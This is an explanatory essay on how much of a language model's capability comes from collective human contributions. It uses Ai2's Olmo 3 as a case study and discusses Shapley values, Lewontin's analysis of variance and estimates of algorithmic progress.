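# How much of AI capability comes from collective human contributions

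## What an AI system is made from and who supplies it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding assistants and many other current artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on language models. The core of a language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. The examples come largely from web pages, papers and program code that people wrote for their own reasons. People also devised the training methods and wrote most of the software, and a company or institute pays to put everything together.

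The question is how much of an AI system's capability comes from the collective work of many people, and how much from the organization that assembled the system. Capability means what a system can do, which researchers usually measure with test scores. Knowing what a system is made from helps in dividing up the credit.

Outsiders cannot find out what most AI models are made from. Some developers keep their models on their own servers. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, but many of these developers withhold the training data. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, noted in November 2026 that researchers often have only the final weights. Its own Olmo models are an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 published their data, code and intermediate versions.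 Ai2 has since released newer models, but the five in its *Introducing Olmicro* are small base models, while the Olmo 3 record covers the whole process from web pages to finished assistant. Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial systems, so it is a better guide to the kinds of parts in other systems than to their proportions.

### From corpus to working system

Work on a model starts with the corpus, the collection of documents used in the first stage of training. Olmo 3's corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 76% come from ordinary web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from code on GitHub and 2.6% from mathematical web pages. Scientific papers in their original typesetting code make up just under 1%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

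Most of the raw material is discarded before training. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They cut these to 38.8 billion by filtering out spam, adult sites, very short pages and languages other than English, then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. A small program, trained on sets of chatbot conversations and answered questions as examples of quality, then scored each page. The team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. This work is curation, which means extracting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing existing data rather than writing anything new. The team chose the final mix after training many small models on different proportions, and it contains far more science and software than the web at large.

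The next step is pretraining, in which the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. Ai2 pretrained the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

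Besides data and compute, a model requires a recipe, which consists of the architecture, the optimizer and the settings. Olmo 3 is a transformer, an architecture built around attention, a mechanism that lets each token's representation draw on those of earlier tokens. Comparing every token with all earlier ones takes a lot of computation in long texts, so three out of every four layers in Olmo 3 are limited to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Attention alone carries little information about word order, so a position encoding adds it. The optimizer is the rule for changing the model's parameters in response to each prediction error. Most language models use a variant of Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014.

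Nobody can afford to try out recipes at full size. Scaling laws make small trials informative. They are formulas that researchers fit to the results of models of different sizes, and a typical one has the form

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the prediction error on unseen text, C is the training compute, and E, a and b are constants estimated from the runs. Error falls smoothly as compute grows, but each further reduction costs more than the last. Test scores are less orderly. Small models often do no better than chance at mathematics or multiple-choice questions, so a better recipe may leave no trace in the score. Ettinger and colleagues therefore judged their small models by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, which can improve well before the model gets anything right. They developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer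 and then applied it to the larger one.

Ai2 adds two short training stages between pretraining and post-training. The first, midtraining, uses data rich in mathematics, code and worked questions. The second uses long documents to raise the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. On Ai2's set of mathematics tests, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after pretraining and 69.7 after midtraining, although midtraining accounted for less than 4% of the tokens up to that point. The score fell to 61.4 after the long-document stage.

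Ettinger and colleagues tested one ingredient of midtraining with an ablation, an experiment that removes a component and measures how much performance drops. They removed the examples of step-by-step reasoning and of following instructions, and kept the total number of tokens the same. The average over all tests fell from 50.7 to 48.8, and the mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1. Other data filled the gap, so the drops show only how much more these examples helped than the same number of extra tokens from the rest of that particular mix.

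Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, this took three steps. The model first learned to imitate worked answers, then learned from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers, and training reinforced those that scored well. A program scored answers by checking them against a known result or by running the code, and another model graded the open-ended ones. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the larger model scored 66.2, 70.7 and 72.5 after the successive steps, and 78.1 after Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another three weeks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements across the field increasingly come from post-training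 and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, though more computing power in pretraining still helps.

Scores of this kind come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Testers and users reach the model through a harness, the software that manages its prompts, memory and tools, and how well the two fit together can matter a great deal. In one midtraining trial, Ettinger and colleagues left the special markers that separate chat turns in the training data. The model scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 49.4 for the same data without the markers. It could probably still do the arithmetic, but it kept printing the markers, and the software that extracts the answers could not handle them.

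### The parts of Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues give an origin for nearly every component. The researchers in the right-hand column are those whom they credit.

| Part | What Olmo 3 uses | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion tokens of text | The authors and publishers of the pages |
| Crawl | 104 snapshots of the web; a separate crawl for academic PDFs | Common Crawl, a nonprofit; Ai2 for the PDFs |
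| Filters | Cleaning rules from DCLM, an open project on corpora; fastText for detecting language; new deduplication software | Li and colleagues (DCLM); Meta (fastText); Ai2 |
| Tokenizer | An adaptation of cl100k, which cuts text into tokens | OpenAI, then Ai2 |
| Attention | Transformer attention, with a limited window in most layers | Vaswani and colleagues; Beltagy and colleagues; Dao for fast code |
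| Position encoding | RoPE, with the YaRN method for longer texts | Su and colleagues; Peng and colleagues |
| Optimizer | Settings largely as in OLMo 2, the previous model | Ai2, on top of published methods |
| Training framework | OLMo-core, which runs on PyTorch | Ai2; the developers of PyTorch, a project that began at Meta |
| Chips | Up to 1,024 H100 processors | Nvidia |
| Post-training questions | About 2.25 million examples in the first step, many of them one question with several answers | Chatbot users, volunteers, open dataset projects |
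| Post-training answers | Mostly the output of other models | Alibaba (QwQ and Qwen 3), DeepSeek (R1) |

The data in the last row came partly from other AI models. In the first step of post-training, roughly three quarters of the examples fall into categories that Ettinger and colleagues attribute to Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For the second step, they took the better answer in each pair from a large Qwen 3 model and the worse one from a very small Qwen 3 model. Data that a model produces and no person writes is called synthetic data, and training one model on another's output is called distillation. Alibaba has released the weights of these models but not their training corpora. Even for a fully open model, then, nobody outside the supplier can list everything that went into it or trace all of it back to human authors.

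### Kinds of contributor

The largest group, by volume of text, is people who wrote for some purpose other than training AI. They were running a shop, publishing a paper, correcting an encyclopedia or trying to get a program to work. Chatbot users also belong to this group, because WildChat, a public collection of their conversations, supplied questions for all three steps of post-training.

Paid annotators and experts are harder to see in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues employed manual annotators to identify which types of document to exclude from the corpus for privacy reasons, and about 7,000 reinforcement-learning questions come from a collection of college-level exam questions written by subject experts. Ettinger and colleagues seldom state who was paid. Other data came from volunteers, who wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant and many of the multilingual examples in Aya. A commercial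 developer may well rely more on specialists hired to write problems and grade answers, so Olmo 3 is probably a poor guide to the rest of the industry in this respect.

Volunteer and paid programmers supply the tools, often working on the same project. PyTorch is one such project, and there are many smaller ones. During reinforcement learning, for example, Ai2 generated mathematical answers with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and checked them with SymPy, a free algebra package.

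Researchers who publish methods overlap with the programmers, but they contribute ideas and evidence that those ideas work. The reinforcement-learning algorithm shows how heavily a developer can draw on published methods. Ai2 started from GRPO, a method published by Shao and colleagues, and made seven changes to it. Ettinger and colleagues trace six of the changes to earlier work or common practice. They present the seventh, a more efficient way to refill a batch after useless examples have dropped out, as new, though it is also a version of somebody else's technique.

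The developer combines all this and pays for it. The initial 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes salaries and most of the experiments that led to the recipe. Ai2 also collected the academic PDFs, wrote the deduplication software and created several of the midtraining datasets. Ai2 (2025) reported a joint award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for a project on open AI infrastructure led by Noah Smith, who co-wrote *Olmo 3*, but did not tie the money to this model. Nvidia therefore both supplies the chips and funds the institute.

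A single dataset can contain work from several of these groups. For midtraining, Ai2 selected academic discussion forums on Reddit and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. In a small trial, adding these questions raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about three points over web pages alone. The gain depended on the people who posted, the model that rewrote their posts (with its own unlisted contributors) and the Ai2 staff who thought of the exercise, but the trial does not show how much each contributed.

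### Three questions

A list of a model's training data does not show how much each source contributes to its capability. Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, and questions and answers that a model generated from Wikipedia passages make up 3% of the midtraining data, but neither percentage measures what Olmo 3 would lose without the encyclopedia. That depends on how the model's performance would change if some part were missing, smaller or different. Experiments and statistical comparisons can address this, at least for one ability at a time, but there may be no single figure for "capability" as a whole. When Ettinger and colleagues tried a midtraining mix with more mathematics, code and reasoning and no question-answering data, the mathematics score rose from 57.3 to 60.8, while the score for answering questions in free text fell from 73.1 to 65.9.

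If Olmo 3 solves a competition problem, one could credit the ability to the model, to Ai2, to Alibaba, whose model wrote the practice solutions, or to the many people who explained mathematics on the web. Two people might agree on everything that caused its success and still disagree about whose ability it is, because they mean different things by having an ability.

The third question concerns the ecosystem, meaning all models, datasets, software, developers and contributors, and the dependencies between them. Studying one model cannot show how varied the ecosystem is, whether most models depend on the same web crawl, the same chips and the same few models as teachers, or whether people continue to write the material that later models will need.

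Knowing what caused a capability does not settle who owns it or who should be paid for it. Olmo 3 provides a small example. Ai2 found that SwallowMath, a set of mathematical web pages that other researchers had rewritten with Meta's Llama models, improved scores on the MATH benchmark by 16 points in a trial. Because the pages were rewritten with Llama, the dataset carried licence restrictions. Ai2 therefore rewrote web pages from the same source, using the same instructions but with Alibaba's Qwen 3, and got a somewhat larger dataset that improved scores by 18.5 points. This changed the legal position but left the benefit to the model about the same. The people who wrote the original pages had no part in either arrangement.

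## What it means to give a contributor a share of a capability

Ai2's trials with SwallowMath support two answers to how much that dataset contributed. It contributed 16 points if we measure the gain it brought, or nothing if we compare it with Ai2's own replacement, which did better. Both answers are right, so a claim that some group accounts for a certain percentage of a capability has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure.

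### Three measures

Suppose a set K of contributors produces a system, and let v(S) be the score that a group S of them would reach without the others. A contributor, which game theorists call a player, may be a person, an organization or an input such as a corpus.

The loss on removal of contributor i is the drop in score when i is missing and nothing takes its place:

v(K) − v(K without i)

Machine-learning researchers call this leave-one-out. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes applying it to a single training example by training a new model without the example and comparing that model's performance with the original's. Some methods that score single documents estimate this difference without retraining.

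The loss on substitution is the drop in score when the next-best thing available, i′, takes the place of i:

v(K) − v(K with i′ in place of i)

This is negative if the replacement is better, as it was for SwallowMath.

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the whole score among the contributors:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the size of S, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when contributors join one at a time in random order, and the second is what i adds to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds over every possible order of joining. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). His later paper *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967)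 described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

The Shapley value is appealing because of four properties, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists in a proposal for pricing training data. The shares add up to the total. Equivalent contributors receive equal shares, and a contributor who adds nothing receives nothing. A contributor's share in two tasks combined is the sum of its shares in each. No other rule has all four properties. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) credits Ghorbani and Zou with suggesting in 2019 that researchers use this rule to value training data.

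The measures can diverge widely. Suppose data, code and compute together score 90, and any two of them score 0. Removing any one lowers the score by 90, so the three losses sum to 270, three times the actual score. The Shapley value averages what each one adds over the six orders in which the three can join. Only the last to join adds anything, and each comes last in two of the six orders, so each receives 90 × 2/6 = 30. If another corpus could replace the original and give a score of 80, removing the original would lower the score by only 10.

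So the same corpus is worth 90, 30 or 10, although the finished system hasn't changed. Without the corpus, a developer that cannot get any other data would lose 90, and one that can use the second corpus would lose 10. The 30 comes from dividing up the 90 according to a rule, and is not a forecast of what any developer would lose if data were missing.

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a player, as some variations on the example show.

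| Who supplies the data | Shapley value of all data together | Code | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One supplier, plus an unused corpus that would give 80 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 1,000 authors, all of them necessary | 89.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 authors, any 100 of them sufficient | 0.9 | 44.5 | 44.5 |

Counting the spare corpus as a player cuts the original's share from 30 to 10 and gives the spare 6.7, although nobody trained on it. If 1,000 authors are all necessary, they, the code and the compute make 1,002 players with equal shares, so the authors together get nearly everything. If any 100 of the authors are enough, they add something only when code and compute both join before the hundredth author. That happens in about 1% of the possible orders, so the authors' joint share falls to about 1%.

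One could treat all the authors as a single player and get back to 30. *Fast-DataShapley* groups training data this way, though it does so to speed up computation. Whoever chooses the groups then strongly influences the result.

### One author and all authors together

The authors of web pages are much more like the last row of the table than the row above it, since a model can do without almost any one of them. Scaling laws give a rough idea of how little one would matter. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

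L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last term is the part of the error that more data would reduce. They put β at 0.28. If D falls by 1%, this term grows by a factor of 0.99^−0.28, or about 1.0028, which is an increase of 0.28%. For Chinchilla, the model they built on the strength of these results, the fitted constants put the data term at about 0.14 in a total error of 1.92. Losing 1% of the data would therefore raise the total by about 0.02%, probably far too little for a benchmark to register.

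If the corpus is divided into 100 equal slices, removing any one raises the data term by 0.28%, so the separate losses add up to only 28% of the term. Removing 99 of the 100 multiplies the term by 3.6. The formula does not apply when all 100 are removed, because B / D^β grows without limit as D approaches zero, but a model with no data learns nothing. The separate losses for slices of text add up to far less than the whole because the slices can substitute for one another, whereas those for data, code and compute added up to far more because each input was useless without the others.

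This calculation treats all parts of the training data as alike. Removing only the mathematical web pages from Olmo 3's corpus would presumably hurt its mathematics much more than removing the same amount of text at random, but the formula gives the same answer for both. The data term also reflects the amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute it to training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, so cutting D by 1% also cuts computation. A developer could keep the number of steps the same by repeating other pages, as Ai2 did with its best ones, and the cut would then probably do even less harm.

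The exponent is uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart by converting the colour of each point back into an error value, and their fit gave an exponent of 0.366. Hoffmann's team confirmed to them that its own fitting procedure had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports 0.353 for a different corpus, assuming that α and β are equal. With these exponents, losing 1% of the data raises the data term by 0.35% to 0.37%.

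Extrapolating any of these fits very far would be unwise. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published sets of training runs for fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given error. Imperfect optimization explains part of that spread, but on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. Estimating the effect of losing 1% is a much safer use of a scaling law because it stays close to the experimental conditions.

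Theory also predicts tiny individual shares. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one owner's dataset fixed and add more and more other owners, drawn at random from a population. The Shapley value of the fixed owner approaches

(size of the dataset / average size) × c × (log I) / I

where I is the number of owners and c measures how the dataset differs from the rest in ways that affect the score. With a million owners, (log I) / I is about 0.000014. An owner whose data look just like everyone else's has a c of zero and receives less than this formula's usual scale. The proof assumes that the score depends on the mix of data and not on the amount, so it leaves out whatever a model gains from sheer quantity. Tamine and colleagues also point out that the Shapley value exists only for a fixed set of players and that there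 is no standard way to let the number grow. They had to choose one.

An older branch of game theory deals with crowds. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, Aumann and Shapley (1968) extended the Shapley value to games in which no individual player has any special significance. Economists were using such games to model mass phenomena. Without contradiction, players of one kind can together have a substantial share in these games even though each has a share of zero. This fits the people who wrote the web quite well.

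### Explaining differences and explaining a result

Many published percentages come from comparing systems with one another, which raises another problem. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) describes it in genetics, where researchers were arguing about how much of a trait such as IQ was due to genes and how much to environment.

Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. He argues that when causes interact, it is impossible in principle to say how much of a single result each produced. The Shapley value does not solve this problem. It would give each man half the wall, since neither could build it alone, even if one had worked for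 a week and the other for an hour.

Geneticists had turned to a question they could answer, which was how much of the variation among individuals goes with each cause. The analysis of variance splits each individual's distance from the average:

distance from the average = effect of genotype + effect of environment + interaction + remainder

A genotype's effect here is the average trait value among individuals who have it minus the average for the whole population. Lewontin objects that these averages depend on which genotypes and environments are common. A gene may strongly affect a trait yet explain none of its variation because everyone carries the same version. Genes may also account for all of a trait's variation even though a simple change in environment can completely change the trait, as when doctors treat an inherited metabolic disorder.

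The same thing happens with AI models. Suppose a model's score is the quality of its corpus times its compute. Four laboratories use the same corpus, of quality 3, with compute of 10, 15, 20 and 30. They score 30, 45, 60 and 90, and compute explains all the differences. Four other laboratories all have compute of 30 and use corpora of quality 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. They get the same four scores, but here the corpus explains all the differences. The corpus accounts for none of the best model's lead in the first group and all of it in the second, even though that model is identical in both.

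An input that every developer has explains no differences between their models, however much they depend on it. Nearly all language models use the transformer architecture and text from the web, so a comparison of models will tend to miss the contribution of both. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, apply the Shapley value to differences in score among 809 models, and the share they attribute to compute depends on which models they include.

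Lewontin also warns against reading an input's share of variance as the amount of variance that would disappear if everyone had the same input. In the same imaginary industry, suppose that equal numbers of laboratories have corpora of quality 1, 2 and 3, and that half of each group has compute of 10 and half has 30. The variance of the scores is 733. If every laboratory then switches to the best corpus, the variance rises to 900, because differences in compute affect scores more when the corpus is better.

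He allows one exception. If the effects of the causes simply add up, so that a given change in one has the same effect whatever the level of the other, the analysis of variance does recover how the causes work. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for language models meets this condition, because it is a sum with one term for parameters and another for data, but it fits only over a limited range. The five runs with the fewest tokens for their size had much higher errors than the formula implies, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main estimate. Some other researchers use formulas in which the terms interact. Additivity in prediction error also does not carry over to test scores, because test scores do not follow the error smoothly.

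Later critics have mostly disputed other parts of the argument. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between statistical effects and measurable factors, which tends to hide how hard it is to get from observed differences to the genes and conditions behind them. If anything, that is a reason for more caution. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that one cannot credit either genes or environment with a single individual's trait, but holds that one of them may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Statements about populations can therefore be true and interesting, but they should not be read as statements about how any one system came to work.

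### Whether shares help with decisions

A defender of shares can accept all this and reply that people still have to decide what to fund and whom to pay, and that a figure that describes nature poorly may be good enough for a stated purpose. Lewontin himself allowed that the analysis of variance can help predict how fast selection will change a population, although he thought this purpose academic and wanted a finer breakdown for it. The reply is good, but it applies to fewer decisions than one might expect.

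Suppose a developer has trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and now has the budget for twice the compute. It can double either the parameters or the tokens for the same cost. On the original fit, doubling the tokens lowers the error by 0.025 and doubling the parameters lowers it by 0.018, so the developer should buy data. On the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, either choice lowers the error by 0.017. The developer therefore needs to know which fit is right. Knowing that data accounts for, say, a third of Chinchilla's present ability would not help it decide where to spend more money.

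Funding decisions of this kind have large effects. Chinchilla used as much training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the team's other two methods and the later refit, whereas the original formula would have recommended about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the practical guidance holds up under a range of changes to the analysis.

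When a developer is buying a corpus, the relevant figure is the loss on substitution, which is how far the score falls if another corpus is used instead. If the corpus gives a score of 90 and the developer has another that gives 80, it should pay no more than the 10 extra points are worth to it.

Shares do help when several parties have already agreed to divide a fixed sum. Tamine and colleagues give the case of retailers who pool their data on customers' browsing and purchases to train a better advertising model. The parties are known, they can agree on how to measure the result, and they want a rule that divides exactly the proceeds, which the Shapley value provides. If each retailer instead demanded the amount that would be lost without it, the demands could exceed the proceeds, as the 270 exceeds the 90.

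Calculating it exactly, however, requires a score for each of the 2^n combinations of n sources, which is more than a million for 20 sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes a method that needs less computation. It samples 64 random orders, reuses results where it can and trains small proxy models. For 20 sources, that means at most 1,280 different non-empty combinations. The retailers would then divide their money according to each dataset's effect on a small model, which might differ from its effect on a large one.

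A decision about a whole class of contributors requires a different measure. Suppose a government is considering whether to support people who publish on the web, because later models will need new text. If developers paid each author according to the loss from removing that author alone, the payments together would reflect only about 28% of the data term, on the fit with an exponent of 0.28. The loss if all the authors stopped would be far greater. Developers could therefore pay a sensible price for each page and still underfund the supply as a whole. The government needs to estimate the effect of losing a large part of the supply, which neither a Shapley value nor the loss from removing a single author measures.

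### Cause, credit and desert

All these measures concern causal dependence. A capability depends on something if the capability would be absent or weaker without it. In this sense, AI capabilities depend on electricity and, very slightly, on a shop's product page, regardless of what anyone intended.

Credit is recognition that a person or group did something, by the standards of a practice such as authorship or invention. It usually depends on who had the idea and who was first. A contributor's credit can be larger or smaller than the capability's causal dependence on them. Kingma and Ba get the credit for Adam even if someone else would have published an equally good optimizer a few months later, in which case the loss on substitution would be close to zero. The people who maintain the power supply get no credit for a model's mathematical ability, although the model could not run without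 them.

Desert is what someone ought to receive, so a conclusion about it needs a moral premise. Effort is one possible basis, and others might be consent, need or the terms of an agreement. An argument can easily move from contribution to desert without such a premise, as *Fast-DataShapley* does when it describes data valuation as a way to assign "the reward the data providers deserve".

The Shapley value gives equal shares to equal contributors and nothing to someone who added nothing. This sounds fair, but "equal" here means equal in effect on the score. A dataset that took ten years to compile and one that took an afternoon receive the same share if they improve the model equally, and a dataset receives the same share whether it was stolen or bought. In the example, the original corpus's share fell from 30 to 10 when the spare corpus was added as a player, although the work behind the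 original had not changed. Prices also fall when a substitute becomes available, so this may be reasonable if the share is treated as a price. Treating it as what contributors deserve would require arguing that people deserve less whenever someone else could have done the job.

A negligible causal contribution does not rule out a moral claim. A novelist may object that nobody asked her before training a model on her books, even if removing them from the training data would have no measurable effect.

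## Statistical comparisons across hundreds of models

Most published estimates of what percentage of AI progress came from each source are based on comparisons of released models. For each model, a researcher collects a test score, an estimate of training compute and a release date, and then fits a formula that relates the three. This costs far less than training new models, and it covers models much larger than a university could afford to build. However, developers chose each model's compute and methods, often together, rather than assigning them at random, so separating their effects requires assumptions.

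### The compute multiplier

Researchers compare the effect of better methods with the effect of more compute by estimating how much compute the better methods save. If a model needs 8 × 10²³ FLOP to score 60% on some test with the methods of 2023, but only 2 × 10²³ with the methods of 2024, the newer methods have a compute multiplier of 4. A developer that uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP with the newer methods gets a model that would have needed 32 × 10²³ with the older ones. The larger figure is the model's effective compute.

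Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019, training a program to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than the original had. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

A multiplier covers compute savings from any source, whether cleaner text or a better optimizer. For this reason, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" to the usual "algorithmic progress" in a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He suspects that most of this progress may come from better data.

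### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that later work usually starts from. They gathered about 231 models with known sizes and scores for predicting text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

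L = A / (N e^(p(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D e^(q(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here L, N and D are error, parameters and tokens as before, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates p and q describe how quickly better methods make parameters and data more effective. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the effective compute from a fixed budget grows at the rate p + q. In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

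Compounded over many years, this rate gives the most quoted figure, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports controlled experiments designed to test that figure, gives the period as 2012–2023. Ho and colleagues gave it as 2014–2023 and called the extrapolation naive, since no two models in their data differ by even 10,000-fold. Compounding also magnifies small errors. Over nine years, a halving every 7.5 months gives about 22,000, while one every 8.4 months gives about 7,400. The ends of the 95% interval give about 190 and 17 million.

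Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. For each pair of models they compared, Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value to divide the improvement between compute and algorithms. They attributed 60–95% to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The share for algorithms was largest in the earliest comparison, between a 2012 network and a 2016 one.

But "compute" in this division consists of more parameters and more text. Between an early transformer of 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, the larger amount of text accounts for 46% of the improvement. A bigger corpus is a bigger contribution from the people who wrote it, yet this division counts it as compute. The algorithm share may also include better text, because when a newer model learns more from each token, Ho and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause is a better algorithm or better text.

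### Unequal laboratories

The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that they plainly are not, and that this biases the result because a developer decides how much to train after seeing how well its methods work. He simplifies the formula to the data term, which in logarithms becomes

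ln L = ln B − β ln D − βr(Y − Y₀) − βε

where r is the yearly rate of progress and ε is a laboratory's advantage over the average for its year, which the researcher cannot observe. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the regression credits the data with some of what the methods did, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of progress too low. If better methods allow a laboratory to manage with less data, the bias runs the other way. Whitfill can see a case for either.

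He simulated the problem with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% a year when a laboratory's advantage correlated at 0.5 with its dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how widely he let laboratories differ, so they mainly show that the bias can be large.

Some evidence suggests that Ho's team overestimated the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho's team obtained about 0.04. Calculating the rate involves dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate this way would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho's team attributed the gap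 to the scale of the models in its data. Even so, Ho conceded in the Epoch AI newsletter that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

One partial remedy is to measure the effect of compute only among models that share a recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this after first building a measure of capability that outlasts any one benchmark. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted

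score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. Each model gets one capability and each benchmark gets one difficulty and one slope, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared through models that took both.

The second step relates capability C to training compute F by C = k ln F + b, where b stands for the quality of methods and data. Meta trained the models in each generation of its Llama family in the same way at four sizes, so the gain from extra compute within a generation gives k directly, unaffected by differences between laboratories. The average k over three generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

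The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no change to a 50-fold fall. The slope from Llama 2 implies a fourfold fall and the slope from Llama 3.1 a 20-fold fall, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also had to apply a slope measured on one company's models to everybody else's, and to assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

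### Separating compute, date and developer

Mertens and colleagues handle unequal laboratories by giving each main developer a term of its own. Their 809 models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and the scores are from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing. The regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score as a fraction. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is 0 at a score of 50% and has no upper or lower limit, which suits a test whose scores level off near the top. There are three periods, ten main developers and three groups for everyone else. The remainder is whatever the other terms do not explain about a particular model.

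Suppose, in round numbers, that models from the same developer and period gain 0.8 in log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that models from the last period score 0.7 higher than those from the first, given the same developer and compute. That gain has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.7/0.8), or about 7.5. If one developer's models also score 0.24 higher than another's for the same compute and period, its methods have the same effect as a further doubling of compute. The actual estimates are close to these. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%, and shared progress is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

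Mertens and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the differences in score. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32%, date and developer together explain 21%, and the remainder is 47%. Among the 122 models from the ten main developers, compute rises to 45%. They also analyze the larger and smaller models among these 122 separately, which makes four samples in total. Across the four, developer effects explain 14–34% of the differences and shared progress explains 3–10%.

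| Sample | Models | Added log-odds from ten times the compute | Multiplier from shared progress | Differences left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 | 47% |
| Ten main developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 | 36% |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 | 32% |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51 | 39% |

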